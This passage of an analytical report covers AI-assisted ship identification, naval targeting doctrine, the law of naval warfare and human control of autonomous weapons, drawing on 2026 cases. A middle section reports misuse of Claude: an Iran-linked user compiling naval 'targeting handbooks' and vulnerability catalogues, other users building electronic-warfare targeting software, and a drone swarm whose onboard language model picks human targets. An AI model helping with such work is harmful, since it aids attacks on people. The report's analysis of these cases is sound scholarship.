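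Staff must do the earlier work in a hurry when a ship is unanticipated. A match may quickly link the ship to existing intelligence, but if the match fails, they know little about it. The Joint Chiefs require the same general standards in both kinds of targeting, but allow staff to describe a fast-moving target in less detail before the attack. They consider the work complete when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves room for judgement about how much is enough.

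An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can shorten the process further. If its crew detect and identify a target they are able to attack, the doctrine allows "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The strike still requires approval, but fewer people may look at the evidence first.

The doctrine also has a category for time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or valuable that the commander diverts forces to attack them. One of the Joint Chiefs' examples is a newly detected vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force. Only the joint force commander can put a target in this category, after assessing and accepting the higher risk. Staffs are supposed to take as many decisions as possible beforehand, which saves time but may leave little to decide when the ship appears except whether it is the right one.

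### NATO's wider definition of a target

Allied forces do not always mean the same thing by "target". The Joint Chiefs define a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for engagement or other action. The United States objected to allied doctrine on this point, stating that its forces conduct joint targeting only against a named adversary in an approved plan or order (NATO, 2016).

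NATO's later edition defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means to create particular effects. The United States agreed to the edition but reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations, because the US definition is narrower.

If an allied force wants to persuade the crew of a neutral tanker to change course, the tanker could be a target for that message under NATO's definition. Under the American definition, it could be a target only if it was doing something for the adversary. Software that labels the tanker a target might therefore be correct in NATO's sense even if nobody has considered attacking it. An officer who reads the label in the American sense could mistake it for a finding that the tanker serves the enemy.

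### MizarVision and the US carriers

In the American procedure, one armed force both finds the target and decides whether to attack. During the 2026 war with Iran, different countries may have done these two jobs. MizarVision, a company in Shanghai, published satellite pictures of US forces in the Middle East just before and after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to FlightGlobal, the company owns no satellites. It uses AI and other tools to analyse commercial imagery and posts the results on social media.

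MizarVision named two aircraft carriers. It claimed that satellites had "continuously tracked" the USS *Gerald R. Ford* after she left Souda Bay in Crete. On 26 February it published pictures of her with aircraft on deck, and pictures of the USS *Abraham Lincoln* off Oman. Two days later it used flight-tracking data and imagery to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the *Lincoln* was operating, and concluded that the aircraft was probably protecting her.

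These posts are poor evidence that software can pick out one ship among many similar ones. Only two US carriers were in the region, they belonged to different classes, and the *Ford* had just left a known port, so an analyst could have named both without comparing small details. Still, MizarVision did establish which ships they were and where they had been, whatever method it used.

Nobody is sure who took the pictures. One possible source is Jilin-1, the Chinese constellation that supplied the optical images for HOSS ReID, but FlightGlobal reports doubts that its pictures are sharp enough. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers said the satellites' orbits pointed mostly to American and European companies. Vantor told FlightGlobal that it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. So locating the target alone may have involved at least two companies, one that took the pictures and one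 that interpreted them.

A published satellite picture gives a ship's position only at the moment the satellite passed. An hour later, a carrier travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of that position, a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After six hours, the circle would cover about 102,000 square nautical miles. To attack the ship, Iran would have needed a newer position or a weapon that could search for it. An old picture could be enough to target a radar or a parked aircraft. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian major general, warned that anything left in one place for 24 hours could now be vulnerable, according to Dagens, relaying ABC's reporting.

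Iran later attacked some of the places that MizarVision had shown, including Al Udeid air base in Qatar and a site in Jordan with an American missile-defence battery. According to FlightGlobal, it is unclear whether Iran used the pictures. The attack on Al Udeid is weak evidence that it did, because Iran would have known about such a large air base anyway. A precise hit on a particular aircraft is stronger evidence, since the attacker needs to know where the aircraft is parked that day. McLachlan cited a hit on an American E-3 radar aircraft, and MizarVision had published pictures of seven E-3s at a Saudi base. But Iran could have learned the aircraft's location from another source.

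According to Dagens, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that MizarVision's tools potentially threatened US operations. This is a weaker claim than saying that Iran had used them in a strike. Ryan Fedasiuk, a US analyst, went further, calling the pictures real-time battlefield information that was "being used to harm American soldiers". China's foreign ministry called reports that a Chinese company was assisting Iranian operations "sensationalistic" and said that such companies used open sources and followed standard industry practice. Even if that is true, it does not rule out Iranian use, because Iran also has access to open sources. The Chinese state reportedly owns 5.5% of MizarVision, which is weak evidence about who directs the company.

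If Iran did use the pictures, MizarVision helped to locate the targets, but Iranian commanders still decided to attack them. The company may still share the blame, because someone who supplies a target's position, knowing what the recipient will do with it, contributes to the attack even without any authority over it. The American government had no authority over Iran's decisions either, but it could try to make targets harder to locate. Planet Labs, a US satellite company, extended an existing delay on releasing pictures of the Middle East and said the government had asked it to limit imagery from the region.

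### The Iran-linked use of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes how a user with links to Iran used the company's language model, Claude, to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built Python programs to identify and track naval positions from public information, and compiled the results in "targeting handbooks".

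The handbooks included the names of US personnel from captions on public military photographs, the transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft, a list of websites that revealed naval movements, and scripts for searching commercial satellite imagery. Claude also helped catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls. Anthropic banned the account and shared information with government authorities.

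Nothing in Anthropic's description indicates that Claude compared pictures of ships, and the company does not report how accurate the tracking was. Public transponder data would also have had the gaps and false tracks described earlier.

Press reports made Iran's role sound more certain than it was. The headline of Ceder (2026), *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, names Iran itself as the user, while Anthropic wrote of an "Iran-nexus threat actor". The same account had been used to develop software for Iranian state systems, which strengthens the link to the government but does not show that the armed forces ordered the handbooks.

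It is also unknown whether anyone used the handbooks in an attack. The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* notes that Anthropic did not address this. National Herald's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* reports that the company called it unclear, but Anthropic's account of the case contains no such statement. Both outlets mention the Iranian attack on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, but this is weak evidence that the handbooks were used, because Iran did not need to track ships to find a headquarters on land.

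The user had nevertheless begun doing the work of a targeting staff. Finding weaknesses in a ship's equipment is part of target development, and a targeting recommendation proposes what to attack. If an Iranian commander had received the handbooks, some of the thinking behind a strike would already have been done, though the commander would still have had to order the strike.

### When a recommendation shapes the decision

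The main objection to a sharp distinction between locating a target and authorising a strike is that modern targeting software does much more than report positions. The Maven Smart System also proposes targets and weapons, and according to Albergotti it helps staff rank their priorities and cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. By the time a commander approves a strike, the software may have influenced most of the choices that led to it.

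Suppose Maven-like software finds 200 possible targets and shows the commander the 20 it ranks highest. The commander examines all 20 carefully and approves 12. Nobody has decided anything about the other 180. If an engineer then changes how the software weighs a ship's speed, five new ships may enter the top 20, and some of them may be attacked even though the commander's standards have not changed.

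Anthropic describes another system that combines these tasks. A user in China used Claude to help build electronic warfare software with about 16 modules. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, recommended which to suppress first, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. The user once changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Such a system could do much of the work between finding a target and approving an attack, although Anthropic does not report that anyone used this software in an operation.

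Even choosing which images to publish can influence an attack. MizarVision could have posted pictures of anything its sources covered, but it chose carriers, radar aircraft and missile batteries. An Iranian planner who followed its posts would have received a selection of valuable targets and their positions.

The reply to this objection is that people influenced commanders' decisions in the same way long before this software existed. Under the 2018 doctrine, staff nominate targets, rank them and mark which of the lower-ranked ones the force will probably lack the means to attack. Weapons planners offer several options in order of effectiveness. Nobody concludes from this that the staff have authorised the attack. The commander can still refuse, and is responsible for the decision. On this view, a recommendation can strongly influence the commander without authorising the attack.

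The reply is right about authority wherever an attack cannot begin without a separate human order, but it is less convincing about judgement. A commander can ask a staff officer why a ship is third on the list, and under the doctrine the reasoning that links each target to the commander's objectives should be available. If the software's output cannot be explained, or there is no time to ask for an explanation, the commander has less information to judge by than before, even though the formal power to refuse is the same.

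The reply is therefore strongest when the person approving the attack can change the recommendation, can see evidence that the software did not select, and has time to use it. That person must also answer the questions the software left open, such as whether the folder is accurate and who is aboard. An officer who confirms only the match has checked only the location. The officer's click may count as authorisation even if nobody has asked those questions.

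Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that relying too much on machine outputs risked "short-circuiting critical human review". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that criminal liability for mistakes becomes ambiguous if people rubber-stamp an AI system's recommendation. One could still name the person who approved the strike, but it would be harder to establish what that person had decided.

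The reply fails entirely for a weapon that acts on its own recommendation. Anthropic found a group in Russia, probably freelancers, using Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones. Their design allowed a small language model on each drone to select targets, including people, and to order detonation without human involvement. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a strike. If the drones worked as intended, a person could still authorise the launch, but nobody would authorise the attack on the target each drone chose.

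## When an identified ship may lawfully be attacked

Whether a navy may lawfully attack a ship it has identified depends on the ship's type, what it is doing, where it is and whom an attack would hurt. All of these can change even though it is still the same ship.

### Where the rules come from

No single modern treaty covers naval warfare, so lawyers draw the rules from older treaties, what states do, and manuals that try to restate both. One such manual is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). Legal and naval experts convened by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law wrote it in a personal capacity, so it does not bind any state.

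According to a complaint published in Defense One (2023), parts of that manual, such as special protection for vessels doing environmental work, do not reflect what states actually do. Experts from six countries wrote *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* to restate only existing law. Its second edition appeared in 2025 with no major changes of theme, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

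Both manuals start from the rule that a force may attack only military objectives. Under the San Remo wording, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

### Warships and the ships that serve them

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by four conditions:

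- It belongs to the armed forces of a state.
- It bears external marks that show its nationality.
- A commissioned officer, whose name is on the service list, commands it.
- Its crew is under regular armed forces discipline.

An image can directly show only a ship's external marks. A correct match to a known frigate helps with the rest, because the navy already knows who owns and commands that frigate. Without a match, a ship's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is a warship. A customs or police vessel may be grey and carry a gun, but it isn't a warship if it belongs to a civilian service.

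According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, which deals with the 2026 war with Iran, enemy warships are military objectives by nature and may be attacked without warning, even if they have committed no hostile act. The same applies to naval auxiliaries, such as supply ships that the armed forces own or exclusively control. A merchant ship can temporarily become an auxiliary, as the British-registered *Atlantic Conveyor* did before Argentina sank it in 1982. If an image-matching system's reference library still listed such a ship as a merchant vessel, the system could identify the ship correctly but give the wrong legal status.

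Lawyers disagree about whether a boat with nobody aboard can be a warship. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* accepts a remote commander and crew, while some scholars read Article 29 as requiring people on board and treat uncrewed attack boats as weapons. An enemy may destroy the boat under either view, so the dispute mainly affects what the boat itself may do, such as capture merchant ships.

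### Merchant ships

A merchant ship is a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective. Navies have traditionally dealt with merchant ships by capture. A warship stops and searches the ship and may take it to port, where a prize court decides who owns it. Outside neutral waters, a navy may capture an enemy merchant ship whatever its cargo, but may attack it only if it is a military objective. The annotated *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) adds that a ship exempt from attack may still suffer incidental damage when a force attacks something else.

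Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship may become a military objective through conduct such as laying mines, carrying troops, refuelling or resupplying warships, gathering intelligence, sailing in a convoy with enemy warships or resisting search.

A neutral merchant ship has more protection. A navy may not attack it merely because it is armed. If the navy reasonably believes that the ship is carrying contraband (goods bound for enemy territory that could be useful in war), it must first warn the ship, and may attack only if the ship then clearly refuses to stop or resists.

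A merchant ship's flag helps to decide which rules apply to it. An enemy flag is conclusive evidence that the ship is an enemy ship, but a neutral flag is only initial evidence of neutrality, because the ship's registration, ownership or charter may show that it serves the enemy.

Each item on the list of conduct can be read as a separate ground for attack, or only as an example, in which case the ship must still pass both tests for a military objective. The American and Norwegian military manuals are closer to the first reading, while the British and Danish ones support the second. Suppose a merchant ship with an unknown cargo keeps ignoring orders to stop. On the first reading, that refusal may be enough to make an attack lawful. On the second, the navy also needs grounds to believe that the ship contributes to military action, which may be what it wanted to find out by searching the ship.

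### Protected ships and people in the water

The San Remo Manual exempts several kinds of enemy vessel from attack, including hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, passenger ships carrying only civilians, small coastal fishing boats, lifeboats and ships that have surrendered. These vessels are protected only while they keep to their innocent role, submit to inspection and do not intentionally obstruct military forces.

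A vessel that breaks these conditions may be attacked only if the attacker cannot divert or capture it and has no other way to control it. The breach must also be serious enough that the vessel has become, or can reasonably be assumed to be, a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate. The attacker must also warn a hospital ship and, where appropriate, give it a reasonable time to comply. If there is doubt about whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

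States may notify one another in advance of what their hospital ships look like, which gives matching software a useful reference library. Under the manual, markings only help others identify a hospital ship and do not create its protection, so the ship does not lose that protection because of poor visibility or a failed match.

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects shipwrecked members of the armed forces and requires the parties, after each engagement, to take all possible measures to search for and collect survivors. A force may not order that there be no survivors. An attacker may therefore have to help shipwrecked sailors who were lawful targets while aboard their frigate, provided they are no longer fighting.

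### Harm to civilians and precautions

An attack on a clear military objective can still be unlawful. The attacker must do everything feasible to ensure that it attacks only military objectives, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. It must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If this becomes apparent during the attack, the attacker must cancel or suspend it.

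Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, calls for "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea, but its more detailed rules on attacks call for "feasible" ones. The Newport Manual treats "reasonable" as a lower standard, while the International Committee of the Red Cross sees little practical difference.

Naval lawyers often treat the ship as the target, with the crew's protection depending on the ship's status. Contrario ICL's *When War Reaches the Sea, Who Protects Civilian Sailors?* (2026) takes a similar view of merchant crews. It describes them as civilians who lose their protection from deliberate attack if they take a direct part in the fighting or serve aboard a ship that has become a lawful target.

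That leaves open whether the deaths of people aboard still count in judging proportionality. Norway's 2025 manual treats the status of the people aboard as irrelevant to whether an attack on the ship is lawful. The American handbook does not generally require a commander to assess them individually, unless there is particular information about them. The Red Cross holds that civilians and wounded people aboard count. The Newport Manual describes the question as unsettled for passengers on a merchant ship that has become a target.

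The difference could determine whether an attack goes ahead. If a tanker carrying fuel for one patrol boat has 25 civilian sailors aboard, a commander who counts only civilian harm on nearby vessels may find none, while one who also counts the crew must weigh up to 25 deaths against a modest military advantage.

### What an image can help to answer

An image is most useful for questions about what is visible now:

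| Legal question | What an image may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an enemy warship? | Flag, weapons, a match to a known frigate | Whether it still belongs to the enemy navy |
| Is it a protected vessel? | Red crosses, fishing gear | Whether it is keeping to its protected role |
| Is it surrendering? | A white flag, crew in lifeboats | What the captain has ordered |
| Can it still fight? | Fire, a heavy list, wrecked launchers | Whether the remaining weapons work |
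| Are there shipwrecked people? | People in the water or on wreckage | Whether there are others out of sight |
| Who controls a merchant ship? | Flag, name, company colours | Ownership, charter and orders |
| What is it carrying? | Deck cargo, how low the hull sits | What is in the tanks and who will receive it |
| What would an attack achieve? | Position, other ships nearby | The enemy's plans and the effect of losing the ship |

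The visible evidence can still mislead. Under the San Remo Manual, a warship may fly a false flag except while launching an attack, but it may never pose as a hospital ship. A sign may also be missing only because the sensor is too coarse to show it. A swimmer's head and shoulders fill less than one pixel in a satellite image with 0.75-metre pixels, so a sea that looks empty in such an image is no evidence that there are no survivors. A drone's camera at close range could provide much better evidence.

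### An enemy frigate under way

When a drone finds a frigate at sea and software correctly matches it to one in the enemy's navy, the attacker may strike it if it is still an enemy warship, is outside neutral waters and is not exempt from attack. The frigate need not be threatening anyone, but the attacker must follow the rules on precautions and civilian harm.

During the war with Iran, an attack sank the Iranian frigate IRIS *Dena* south of Sri Lanka. Two other Iranian navy ships, IRIS *Bushehr* and IRIS *Lavan*, ended up in Sri Lanka and India, which, as neutral states, interned the ships and their crews. Just Security's experts considered the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian warships lawful because of the ships' status and because they were apparently outside neutral waters. The *Dena* would have been off limits in neutral waters, so whether a strike is lawful can depend as much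 on an accurate position as on a correct match.

Lawyers mostly agree on this case unless civilians are involved. If the frigate has just rescued 40 people from a sinking ferry, their presence does not affect whether it is a lawful target under Norway's approach. Under the American handbook, a report of the rescue could be the particular information that requires a fuller assessment. In the Red Cross's view, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to the rescued people.

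### The same frigate surrendering

Ten minutes later the frigate stops, lowers its flag and raises a white one. Its match score may not change, but the attacker is no longer allowed to fire. The sources differ slightly on when a surrendering ship becomes protected from attack. The San Remo Manual exempts ships that "have surrendered", while Just Security's experts rule out an attack once a ship has unambiguously indicated that it intends to surrender.

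Most of the difficult cases fall between clear resistance and clear surrender. A stopped ship may have engine trouble, and a burning frigate may still have working missiles, so visible damage alone is not surrender. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which is illegal, but the possibility makes commanders cautious about ambiguous signs. When an image doesn't show whether a crew is surrendering, radio contact could settle the question.

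Long-range weapons increase the risk that a ship's status will change before impact. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres. If the frigate raises the white flag five minutes after launch, the picture that supported the decision to fire was accurate then but is now out of date. The attacker should call off the missile if it can. If it cannot, the launch may still have been lawful based on what the commander knew at the time, but a second missile would need a new justification.

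### A tanker said to supply enemy forces

Suppose the software correctly identifies a tanker that, according to an intelligence report, "supplies the enemy", which could mean several things. If the tanker is refuelling warships at sea, it is acting as an auxiliary, and the case for attacking it is strong. The case is much weaker if it once carried naval fuel but now carries cooking oil. Just Security's experts accept an attack on an enemy merchant ship only while it qualifies as a military objective.

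Lawyers disagree about whether the law permits an attack on the tanker if it carries oil for export and the enemy spends the income on the war. The traditional view, which those experts share, is that export income is too remote from military action to make the tanker a target. The United States argues that forces may attack objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight. A navy might still be allowed to capture the tanker on either view, but on the American view it may also be allowed to sink the ship.

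In late 2025, Ukrainian sea drones hit the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, two empty tankers on their way to the Russian port of Novorossiysk. Both flew the flag of Gambia, a neutral country. In the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (2025), the law professor Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg argues that there were good reasons to treat them as enemy ships, because they were presumably operating for the Russian government. Ukraine could then have captured them, but it could not rely on the rules for destroying captured ships because it had apparently made no effort to take the crews to safety first.

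The attacks were therefore lawful only if the tankers were military objectives. Heintschel von Heinegg doubts that they met the traditional definition, but thinks they met the American one. He also suggests that few governments protested because states are becoming more willing to accept the American view. The lack of protest is weak evidence of a change in the law, since a government may keep quiet because it supports Ukraine. He acknowledges that the question is not settled.

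The United States has also attacked tankers during its conflict with Iran. In the 1980s, by contrast, the US Navy escorted merchant ships through the Gulf, and the US government condemned attacks on neutral ones. ThePrint reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration described its actions as limited military operations and maritime enforcement, not a formally declared war. That description does not determine which law applies, because under the San Remo Manual the rules bind the parties from the moment they use armed force, whether or not anyone has declared war.

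Identifying the tanker does not settle any of these disputes. A satellite image may show from the waterline that a tanker is full, but not whether the oil is for a frigate, a power station or a foreign buyer.

### A fishing boat that reports naval movements

When a small fishing boat near the coast radios the positions of warships to the enemy, the legal question is whether it has lost its special protection and become part of the enemy's intelligence system. A captain who mentions a passing destroyer to other boats has probably not done enough for the boat to lose protection, but one who patrols an assigned area and reports every hour to a naval headquarters probably has.

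Lawyers have not agreed where to draw the line between these two captains, and state practice does little to settle the question. The problem could become very large in a conflict involving China, whose maritime militia consists of nearly 200,000 fishing vessels, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. These vessels are not formally part of the navy, but they work with the armed forces and are meant to support them in a conflict at sea. A boat's membership in the militia is a reason for suspicion, but does not establish what the boat is doing on a given day.

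Recognition matters more here than for the tanker. Suppose a navy intercepts a radio report and traces it to a patch of sea with three similar boats. Image matching could help the navy follow the right boat over several days and connect it with later reports. But a picture of an antenna cannot show what the crew transmitted, and ordinary fishing boats carry radios too.

Even proof that the boat was spying would not automatically permit an attack. Under the San Remo rules for exempt vessels, a navy must stop or capture the boat instead of attacking it if it can. If the boat's activity remains unclear, the navy must presume that it is not spying.

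### The US strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2025, US forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI to blow up boats...*, in the newsletter The After-Action Report, counts 66 boats and 221 deaths up to a strike on 21 June 2026. Its breakdown adds up to 64 strikes, but some may have hit more than one boat. The main dispute is whether US forces could lawfully kill the people aboard even if they were traffickers, though critics also question whether they were.

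The US government says the country is in a "non-international armed conflict", meaning a war with armed groups, against organisations it has designated as terrorist. The Justice Department's opinion to that effect and the full list of organisations are classified. US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Central and South America, told the Pentagon's inspector general that a designation lets it target a group's members, affiliates and vessels in international waters. The command also maintains that everyone killed was an affiliated member of such a group and was carrying illicit material along a known route. According to The After-Action Report, it has given no names or public evidence for this.

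Critics dispute the first step, that there is a war at all. An armed conflict of this kind normally requires an organised armed group and fighting of some intensity. Drug smuggling is a crime, and the drugs may kill many people, but that does not make it an armed attack. Designating a group as terrorist does not create a war either. If there is no armed conflict, the rules of policing apply, and forces may kill only when necessary to protect life. Critics then have a strong argument, because the US Coast Guard has continued to board such boats in the eastern Pacific without killing their crews. A former State Department lawyer argued in *Foreign Policy* that the strikes are crimes against humanity, a charge that does not require a war.

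Even if there is a war, the government would still have to show that each boat was a military objective and that the people aboard were fighters or otherwise lawful targets. An argument that drug money pays for a group's violence would resemble the disputed American argument about oil exports. The word "affiliates" is also broad enough to cover a hired boatman, and an infrared picture of a speedboat cannot show who hired him or what he knew.

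Whether survivors may be attacked is a separate question. In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, US forces killed 11 people. Two of them had survived the first strike and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them minutes later. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike. If there was an armed conflict, the two were protected as shipwrecked people unless they were still fighting. If there was not, only an immediate threat to life could have justified the second strike. Anyone defending it as an attack on the wreck would have to explain what military advantage remained in destroying the wreck and why that justified killing two people. People had seen the survivors, so better recognition software would not have resolved the legal question.

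Accounts of a March 2026 strike also differ. Southern Command reported three survivors, while Costa Rican authorities told the Associated Press that two people were dead and one was seriously injured. Both accounts could be true if two of the survivors died later, in which case the speed of the rescue would matter.

It is not publicly known whether AI helped find or select any of the boats. Southern Command declined to tell The After-Action Report, citing operational security. It has used the Maven Smart System for years. Cameron Stanley, the command's former science adviser and now the Pentagon's AI chief, told Katrina Manson that the command had used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel that a crew later boarded. An unnamed NGA official told her that Maven had helped detect, classify and interdict more than three dozen suspicious vessels.

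This makes it plausible that Maven was used in the strikes, but does not establish it. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, considers the strikes' speed and steady pace a sign of AI-assisted analysis. The pace is weak evidence, because it could also result from more drones, more staff or looser criteria. A source familiar with the operations told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used Maven in the strikes.

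In March 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked General Francis Donovan, who heads Southern Command, to commit to not using AI in decisions to use lethal force. He said of the previous night's targeting process, "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His answer does not rule out that software found the boat or selected the data, and he did not explain how the people involved had established who was aboard.

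## Degrees of human control before and after launch

When officials say that people made the decision to strike, as General Donovan did, they could mean quite different things. A person may approve each attack, supervise a weapon and stop it if necessary, or set limits within which the weapon attacks on its own. The difference matters for image matching because a missile may compare ships after a person has looked at a picture for the last time.

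### Approving, supervising and setting limits

If a person must approve each attack, the weapon cannot strike until someone has chosen the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact.

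A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Warships can use such weapons against incoming missiles. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. If several arrive together, an operator may not have time to approve every shot.

A person who only sets limits decides in advance where, when and against what kind of target the weapon may act. That person may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

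If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a supervised weapon or one working within limits attacks anyway. With either of these two, looking away for a minute has the same effect as agreeing to the attack. Directive 3000.09 therefore treats a supervised weapon as autonomous, even though the operator can stop it.

One attack can combine these arrangements. A commander might approve an attack on a particular frigate, then launch a missile that has to find the frigate within a set area.

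### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. No treaty defines it, but those who use it generally want more than a person pressing a button. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and that at least one person understand both the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

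On either account, a commander who fires at a frigate should know roughly how the missile recognises ships and what else may be in the area. Neither account specifies how much the commander must know, how reliable the missile must be or how recent the decision must be. One government could accept a decision made ten minutes before impact, while another could insist on being able to call the missile off.

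The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise this judgement. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the 2023 revision kept the wording, which had been central to the American position at the United Nations. The phrase does not require a person to approve every target, and the judgement may come entirely before launch.

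Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the phrase among the ambiguities the revision left unresolved, and the Arms Control Association also notes that the new text still does not explain it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States defended this flexibility by arguing that no single level of judgement suits every situation. That is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a planned attack on a frigate could make missile defence impossible. But without a minimum, it is hard to show that any design falls short. The directive's more specific requirements, such as realistic testing and controls that trained operators can easily understand, are easier to check.

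Judgement and control also do not always occur together. A commander who studies the evidence for an hour and then fires a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement, but has no control after launch. An operator may be able to stop the weapon but have little basis for judgement because the screen shows only a coloured box.

### Matching before approval and after launch

When software matches a ship before a strike is approved, an officer can inspect the result by comparing the new picture with the reference picture, looking at the next-best candidate, checking how old the reference is or asking for another image.

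A missile that matches ships after launch compares its sensor's image with information that people loaded beforehand. Unless a data link sends the image back, nobody sees it, and the missile applies the match threshold that its designers or operators chose before launch.

Matching after launch still has an advantage, because the missile's picture is newer and closer than the one the commander saw. A missile that cannot tell ships apart may hit whatever its sensor finds first. By most accounts, British decoys diverted Argentine missiles towards the *Atlantic Conveyor* in 1982, though the pilots had not set out to attack it. A missile able to recognise a warship might have rejected this converted container ship.

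Two missiles now in service recognise targets in this way, according to their manufacturers. Lockheed Martin says its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can detect and destroy a specific target within a group of ships while relying less on outside information than earlier weapons. The Norwegian company Kongsberg says the infrared seeker on its Naval Strike Missile uses autonomous target recognition to find and hit the correct target.

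These descriptions cover what the missiles are for, not how they performed in tests. They also don't specify whether "recognition" means telling a frigate from a tanker or the much harder task of telling one frigate from its sister ship. The New York Times reported in 2014 that the Pentagon considered the Lockheed Martin missile semi-autonomous, but that its method of choosing between targets was classified.

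### A second ship enters the area

Suppose a commander approves an attack on ship A, an enemy frigate 150 kilometres away. At the speed used in the earlier examples, the missile takes ten minutes to arrive. At 20 knots, the frigate can travel about 6 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square kilometres. Five minutes after launch, ship B, which looks much like ship A, enters that circle.

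Whether the commander approved an attack on ship B depends on what the order covered. The last column shows how Directive 3000.09 would classify a weapon designed to carry out each order:

| The commander approved an attack on | Does the approval cover ship B? | Type of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A | No | Semi-autonomous |
| A particular flotilla that includes both ships | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
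| Any frigate of ship A's class | Yes, if B is of that class | Autonomous |
| Any enemy warship in the area | Yes, if B is an enemy warship | Autonomous |

Under the directive, an operator who selects a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, has chosen the target. Selecting a general class of targets or a particular model does not count, so an order to attack any frigate of one class leaves the choice of target to the weapon.

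In this case the commander approved an attack on ship A alone, but the missile can only look for a ship that fits a description, and ship B may fit it too. Hitting ship B would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander did not intend as targets.

If ship B was a sister ship in the enemy's navy, its status could still have made it a lawful target, although nobody had considered who was aboard or nearby. But shipyards sell frigates of the same design to several navies, so the missile could instead have hit a neutral country's warship.

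The commander can reasonably be held responsible for approving the launch with its known risks, including the risk to ship B, but accepting a risk of hitting a ship is not the same as choosing it as a target. Holding the commander responsible on these grounds also assumes that the commander knew the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a similar ship will be in the circle, and the missile would pick the wrong one half the time. The chance of hitting the wrong ship is then 1%. If ship A were 300 kilometres away, the circle would be four times as large, and the chance would rise to roughly 4%. A commander needs these figures to decide whether to fire, and hearing only that the missile recognises its target is not enough.

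Directive 3000.09 classes missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification depends mainly on what people do before launch, and the directive sets no minimum probability. Ship B's arrival does not change the missile's category, even though the missile must now select one of two ships.

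The definitions do not fully resolve this. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to identify potential targets, but the directive also defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. A missile that compares the two ships and turns towards one of them seems to do both. The Pentagon can reply that the operator had already selected ship A and the missile was only searching for it. That argument holds if the missile can tell the ships apart, but if it cannot, the operator's selection no longer determines which ship it hits.

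A data link could let an operator redirect the missile or call it off, but only if someone noticed ship B, understood the danger and sent the order within five minutes. Alternatively, the missile could be programmed to abandon the attack whenever two ships fit the description. This rule would protect ship B, but an enemy could exploit it by keeping a lookalike or decoy beside every frigate. Commanders therefore have a military reason to avoid the rule, even though it best preserves their original decision. They could still reasonably choose it near neutral shipping, where hitting the wrong ship would be worse than wasting a missile.

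### The American directive and its revision

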